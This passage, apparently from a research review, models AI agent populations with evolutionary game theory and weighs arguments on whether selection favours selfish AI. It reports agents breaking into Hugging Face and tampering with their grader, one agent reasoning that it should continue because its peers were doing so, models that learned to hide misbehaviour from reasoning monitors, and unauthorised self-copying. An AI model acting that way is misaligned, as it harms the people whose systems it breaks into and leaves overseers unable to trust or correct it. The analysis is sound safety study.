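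Both markets in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues used automatic rules, and only the one that measured what the customer wanted improved accuracy. Such a rule is easy to write for arithmetic, but alignment has no comparable answer key. An automatic test of alignment would be vulnerable to the problem in Eicher's simulations, which have no human judges and where deceptive beliefs spread wherever scores and true value diverge.

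A test of capability alone would avoid that problem but would not reward agents for being aligned, so B would be zero in the calculation at the start of this section, and aligned agents would lose for any s above zero. Whether Harris's proposal helps therefore depends on how often human evaluators catch imitators. If they catch more than a fraction s/B of them, their judgement favours alignment, and removing it would do harm. If they catch fewer, they mostly reward imitation, and an objective test would at least stop that.

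### Unlimited self-modification

Agents that design their successors might also change their goals or the rules by which selection works. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) presents an "Alignment Impossibility" theorem, under which stable alignment is possible only if such changes have limits.

The theorem concerns systems in which the shares of different types change at several levels at once, such as agents, goals and forms of governance. At a single level under the replicator equation, mean fitness changes at a rate equal to the variance in fitness plus the effect of the changing shares on the types' fitnesses. If that effect is always smaller in size than the variance, mean fitness rises until all types present are equally fit. Mean fitness is then a Lyapunov function, the kind of quantity used earlier to prove that populations return to an ESS.

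With several levels, change at one level can also disturb fitness at another. Vallier combines these disturbances into one number and proves that if it is below 1, some weighted sum of the mean fitnesses always rises. For two levels, each cross-effect is divided by the margin left at its level after that level's disturbance of itself, and the number is the square root of the product of the two ratios. In Vallier's example it is √[(0.1/0.7) × (0.15/0.8)], or about 0.16, which is well below 1.

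The theorem's main assumption is *full reachability*, which means that some finite sequence of modifications leads from any state of the system to any other. Under this assumption, agents could strengthen the cross-effects until the number reached 1, and the weighted sum would no longer be certain to rise. Vallier concludes that full reachability is incompatible with this guarantee of stability.

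That much is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption, because a system that can reach every state can reach the unstable ones. Vallier goes further in the summary, claiming that unrestricted self-modification "eventually reaches destabilizing configurations". The proof cannot establish this because it includes no probabilities and doesn't specify which modifications agents would choose. The claim would be more plausible if agents kept making every possible change at random, but reaching a destabilizing configuration could then take an extremely long time, as some takeovers did in finite populations.

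An ESS can also be stable without the guarantee. In Hawk–Dove, mean payoff is 1 − 2x², where x is the share of Hawks. A population that starts with few Hawks moves towards the even mixture, and its mean payoff falls from nearly 1 to 1/2. Mean fitness is not a Lyapunov function here and Vallier's condition fails, but the even mixture is still a stable ESS.

The last step of Vallier's proof has a smaller error. It uses a Rock–Paper–Scissors game to show that populations can spiral outwards once the condition fails, but in the payoff matrix given, a win adds exactly as much as a loss subtracts, so populations move in closed loops instead. These loops still rule out a quantity that rises at every step.

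Vallier's theorem concerns only stability, so even a complete proof of instability would establish little about alignment. An all-selfish population can be stable, and limits on modification would protect it as well as they would protect an aligned one. Chassang's definition of evolutionarily stable alignment also requires that humans receive some of the output, a condition Vallier's theorem lacks.

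Another of Vallier's theorems, "Personality Engineering Failure", deals with alignment directly. It assumes that aligned agents are always less fit than unaligned ones, as in the open-trade game, and concludes that the ratio of aligned to unaligned agents shrinks exponentially. Vallier accepts that the conclusion fails if institutions make alignment an advantage. In the closed-trade game, refusal makes it one whenever aligned agents are above the divide. The theorem still shows that designing an agent's goals at the start is not enough if competition keeps rewarding agents without those goals.

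## Whether AI systems form populations of this kind

Every model discussed so far assumes a population that evolves by natural selection, but real AI systems may or may not form one. The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. To apply these conditions to AI, one first has to decide what counts as an individual.

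### What gets copied

There are at least four candidates. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. A deployed agent is a model with its prompt, memory and tools.

| Unit | How it spreads | What changes it | Number of separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone runs or downloads another copy | Further training | Few versions, each with many identical copies |
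| Deployed agent with its files | Someone starts another agent with the same files | Any edit to the files | Possibly thousands on one model |
| Prompt or idea | Agents or people repeat it | Rewording or misreading | As many as there are agents that hold it |
| Company's product line | Customers buy it and rivals imitate it | Redesign between releases | A handful |

How fast selection can work depends on what counts as a generation. With s = 0.1, an aligned majority in the open-trade game lasts about 44 generations. If a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, the majority lasts between 11 and 44 years, since Lo and Zhao put the cycle at three months to a year. If operators copy their most successful agents every hour and each round of copying is a generation, the majority lasts less than two days.

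Some AI systems may have no lasting individuals. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. One product may use dozens of models for a brief task, and no system remains afterwards for selection to favour.

Drexler's description fits less well when an agent keeps its own files. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking such systems for five properties:

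- The system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist.
- Something rewrites or recombines them.
- Rewards, test results or sales favour some versions over others.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through cloud services or robots.

The first four together amount to Lewontin's conditions. The fifth affects how much harm a successful version could do. Rana and Singh also want developers to record which version came from which. These records would supply the fitnesses and mutation rates that this report's formulas need, which nobody can determine by examining a single agent.

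### Exact copying

Boudry and Friederich ask in *The Selfish Machine?* where mutations in AI systems would come from. Cells generally copy DNA with no more than one error per ten billion base pairs, and computers can be more accurate still. If a file of weights contains 10 trillion bits and one bit in a quadrillion is copied wrongly, about 1% of copies will contain an error. But an operator can compare a short checksum of each copy with that of the original and redo any copy that doesn't match, so copying errors in weights add almost nothing to μ.

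Accurate copying can protect aligned agents even when selection favors selfish ones. For 50 agents in the open-trade game with s = 0.5, the expected wait for a selfish takeover is about 40 generations at a mutation rate of μ = 0.001, and about 40 million generations at μ = 10⁻⁹.

Exact copying also protects misaligned agents from mutation. If testers miss a flaw in the original weights, every copy has the flaw and none loses it by accident. Exact copying prevents harmful mutations, but it also prevents back-mutation, which was the only thing that sustained any alignment in the open-trade game.

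But two agents with identical weights can still behave differently, because behaviour also depends on their files. Suppose an agent edits its memory every day, and each day's edits have a 0.1% chance of turning it selfish. After a year, 31% of initially aligned agents will have changed type at least once, and a checksum of their weights would not detect it. For deployed agents, the mutation rate μ therefore depends mainly on revisions to their files.

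Exact copying also lets a company bring back an extinct type by restarting a stored model, which biological populations cannot do. Under the replicator equation, an extinct type never returns. Restarting an earlier model could reverse a takeover, if the company noticed the takeover and still controlled the computers.

### A few models behind many agents

Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If all of them used the same weights, and the weights determined whether they were aligned, then they were one individual for the purposes of selection, and counting agents would greatly overstate the population's size.

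Under the closed-trade formulas, a selfish mutant is far more likely to take over when there are few separate models. Suppose five separately developed models each run a fifth of all agents, and each model counts as one individual in the Moran process. With s = 0.1, about one selfish mutant in 13 takes over, compared with one in 46 trillion if there are 50 separate models. With five models, three selfish ones are enough to pass the invasion barrier.

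Concentration on a few models has some advantages. The long-run aligned share is 40% with five models and 0.6% with 50, since a small population can also return to alignment by chance. Five models are also easier to inspect. But agents on the same model may have different prompts and memories, in which case the population is larger than the number of models. A mutation could then affect one agent, through its memory, or every agent on the model, through the weights. Real systems probably have both kinds of mutation, and the rare shared ones may matter more.

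### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armed forces will adopt whatever AI serves them best. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish, even if no one designs them to be and some developers build altruistic ones.

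In one of Hendrycks's examples, a careful company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally outperform the first. This argument holds as long as nobody responds to the instruction itself. Customers who can see the instructions might prefer the law-abiding agent, just as an agent that visibly refuses unfair offers can get better ones.

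Hendrycks also expects humans to lose influence gradually, as they stop checking an AI's work after months without errors and then assign it broader tasks, including developing its successors. Because AIs might modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. That figure may be too high, because an edit counts as a generation of selection only if the difference it makes has had time to affect which version gets copied. An agent whose success depends on a year of sales, for example, cannot go through a thousand such generations in an hour.

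Hendrycks contrasts this story with a hopeful one in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Its researchers' intentions then shape nearly all advanced AI, which in evolutionary terms removes most of the variation. Hendrycks considers this outcome highly improbable.

"Selfish" here describes a trait's effects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs would count as selfish because it reduces human control.

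### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The result was close to the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing which traits to select.

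On one definition, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Developers will also try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which puts such systems at a reproductive disadvantage.

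Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. They claim that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Hendrycks's best answer is that competition can force breeders to select traits they don't want. A company might prefer an agent with strict limits but have to adopt a looser one because its rivals have done so. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce outcomes nobody intended, but argue that even ruthless competition need not favour selfishness, because selection depends mostly on what consumers prefer.

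Ely and Szentes's self-promoting machines support Hendrycks on this point, since they spread even though people controlled the electricity. The inaccurate agents that Pilgrim and colleagues bred by charging for tokens support him too. Darwin used the term *unconscious selection* for breeding that changes a population without any plan to change it.

The two sides also mean different things by selfishness. For Boudry and Friederich, an agent is selfish if its own survival is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Domestication is a strong argument against expecting such agents. It is a weaker argument that agents will benefit humans, because buyers who don't want an agent to have a survival instinct can still favour one that gives nothing to anyone else. In the open-trade game, aligned agents lose to selfish ones whether a customer, a company or chance does the selecting.

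Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian than it looks, because companies borrow one another's ideas and redesign systems in large leaps. This makes it hard to trace which systems descend from which. But selection can still act on traits, since the replicator equation covers imitation as well as descent.

They also reply to the idea that a selfish AI might fool its breeders by acting tame: such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is right about deliberate deception, but a trait can pass a test without anyone intending it to, as harmful beliefs did in Eicher's simulations, and breeders who rely on the test will then copy the trait.

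### When breeding weakens control

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may soon emerge from current research. Even in their breeder scenario, where humans control reproduction, they think AI differs from farm animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals and plants for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control.

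In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He gives the example of chess programs, which people have selected for ability for decades. The programs are far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

The Price equation shows what would settle this. Measure capability and controllability on scales where each has a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them among the versions that developers compare. Suppose relative fitness increases by a for each unit of capability and by b for each unit of controllability. If copying is faithful, average controllability then changes each generation by

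b + aρ.

If capability and controllability are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), as Boudry's example suggests for chess programs, selecting for capability doesn't reduce controllability. If ρ is −0.5, controllability falls unless developers give it at least half as much weight as capability. They also have to measure it, and if their test has a correlation of only 0.5 with controllability and its errors are unrelated to capability, they have to give the test result at least as much weight as capability.

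Chess programs are weak evidence about ρ for general agents, because a program that can only choose chess moves cannot resist its operator. On the other hand, Boudry cites a finding that newer models score better on alignment tests, which suggests that developers give b some weight. That is reassuring only to the extent that the scores predict behaviour outside the tests.

Müller and colleagues also point out that many people besides developers select AI. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its model may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers bred medieval crops, and that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. That is true of aims on which breeders disagree, but if nearly all of them want cheaper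 output, their choices will still push AI in the same direction.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. The statistics support this, since a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be up to about 300 failures.

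In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point but says that dog breeders worked under the same limitation for millennia. But dogs are not exact copies of each other. A rare fault in one dog's temperament affects that dog and perhaps some relatives, whereas a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy, and any copy may encounter the conditions that trigger it.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

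The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a working example of variation and selection among AI agents. It keeps an archive of agents that write code, picks one, uses a language model to produce an altered version, and tests that version on programming problems. Since the agents are themselves programs, getting better at writing code can also make them better at modifying themselves.

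The system meets all three of Lewontin's conditions: the archived agents differ, new versions inherit their parent's code with changes, and test results affect which agents become parents. Müller and colleagues regard such techniques as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry considers the same system an example of breeding, because humans chose the two sets of programming tests that largely determine reproductive success, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

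Boudry is right about who controls reproduction. The design still poses a problem for alignment, because both sets of tests measure coding ability. If an agent's concern for humans weakened because it was correlated with poor coding, or because the language model tended to leave it out when rewriting, the scores would not reveal the change. An archive helps in practice because it preserves earlier versions that an operator could restore.

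Agents can also change while they work. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent refines its prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during one continuous run. The system can combine these refinements with updates to the underlying model. Such an agent can accumulate many revisions before anyone compares it with the version that passed its tests.

The evidence on whether good behaviour survives repeated revision is discouraging so far, though it comes from artificial settings. In Chassang's farming simulations, commitments to humans weakened under every starting constitution, but the design did not separate the effects of rewriting and selection. Training can have a similar effect on a model's weights. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure,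 the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

Lo and Zhao conclude from their model that, in general, penalties have to be strong enough to make selfish behaviour unprofitable, but that if they are too strong, evading detection becomes more profitable than complying. A breeder who increases penalties without improving detection may therefore select for concealment.

### Ideas that spread between agents

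In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part, according to the reports that Lo and Zhao cite. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Chassang reads the incident as evolution among ideas. The agents did not make full copies of themselves, as far as the official reports suggest, but they shared a message board, and text posted there influenced what other agents did. Chassang borrows Richard Dawkins's term *meme* for an idea that spreads from mind to mind somewhat as a gene spreads through offspring. The individuals in this population are ideas, and an idea's fitness is the rate at which agents adopt it.

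Passages that Chassang quotes from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, support part of this reading. The investigators call the message board critical to the incident because it allowed agents to share discoveries and coordinate. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, another agent with the same task found it and received a file of the first agent's research. The first agent had misunderstood how the grading worked, and the second agent accepted the mistake. A shared mistake is better evidence of inheritance than a shared correct belief, since two agents can easily discover the same truth independently. It isn't proof, because agents built on the same model might also make the same mistake independently.

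The agents also varied. One acknowledged in its written reasoning that the intrusion was outside the intended task, but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another called the others' actions clearly unethical and declined to join.

Lewontin's remaining condition, selection, is harder to establish. It requires that some ideas spread faster than others because of their content. The quoted passages show ideas spreading but do not compare how fast they spread. The agent that continued because its peers were doing so was following the majority, which can spread any idea that is already common. Investigators could test Chassang's reading by counting how many agents read each competing idea on the board and how many then acted on it.

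Even if the incident was closer to contagion than to natural selection, it exposes a gap in the models of trade. Suppose that selfish agents in the closed-trade game also persuade aligned ones to join them. Let each aligned agent convert at the rate β multiplied by the selfish share. The replicator equation then becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(2 − s)x − 1 − β],

and the invasion barrier falls from (1 − s)/(2 − s) to

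(1 − s − β)/(2 − s).

With s = 0.5, the barrier is 33% without persuasion, 17% when β = 0.25 and zero when β = 0.5. If persuasion works in both directions, β is the difference between the two rates, so the barrier would rise if aligned agents were more persuasive than selfish ones.

In the formula, β is relative to the speed at which agents grow by trading. Agents on a message board can change their behavior within hours, while building up enough resources to start more agents may take much longer. β could therefore easily exceed 1 − s, in which case refusing to trade would give no protection and what agents read would matter more than whom they trade with.

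Chassang compares this kind of transmission to plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance between bacteria, sometimes between species. He recommends responding to a serious failure by finding the files that the agents created or used and blocking other agents' access to them. Shutting down the agents alone would leave the ideas available to others. He also suggests training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, keep evidence of it and report it clearly, which would reduce β in the formula.

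### Agents outside human control

All sides agree that selection would be dangerous if AI systems reproduced without human permission. Boudry and Friederich describe this as going feral, like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction or without authorisation. They add that this ability did not evolve, but makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

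Self-copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without mutation, so they spread but do not adapt. An AI that made only exact copies of itself would not adapt either until it or someone else began to change the copies.

Digital evolution has already taken place in closed experiments without a human breeder deciding which code should succeed. In Tierra, a program Boudry describes, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, including some that exploited other parasites.

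Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistance. Control can still succeed if clean-ups remove evasive agents faster than they reproduce. Suppose each uncontrolled agent becomes five between clean-ups, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary agents but only 90% of evasive ones. Ordinary agents then multiply by 0.05 per round and evasive ones by 0.5. The ratio of evasive to ordinary agents grows tenfold each round, yet both types die out. If each agent instead becomes 15 between clean-ups, evasive agents multiply by 1.5 per round, and the clean-ups leave a growing population that is hard to remove.

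Imperfect control can therefore succeed if mutation is unlikely to produce a type that can replace its losses. Chassang draws a related lesson from medicine, where antibiotic doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones. Similarly, agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards may learn to get around them and pass on what they learn. He suggests keeping some of the most capable models out of general use, as doctors do with reserve antibiotics, so that other agents cannot adapt to them.

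Boudry thinks a long contest between feral AI and its pursuers is more likely than a catastrophe. Malware and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues would go further and place all AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control, because they think people should act before they are certain of the danger when the possible harm is irreversible. Boudry objects that this principle leaves out the benefits people lose through delay. He cites governments that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them.

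Escaped agents would start with the traits people had bred into them, but Lo and Zhao show in their model that alignment established by human control gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless humans continue to favour aligned agents in some other way. If giving to humans reduces an escaped agent's growth by a tenth and nothing offsets the loss, the open-trade calculation applies. How long an aligned majority would last then depends on how quickly the agents reproduce.
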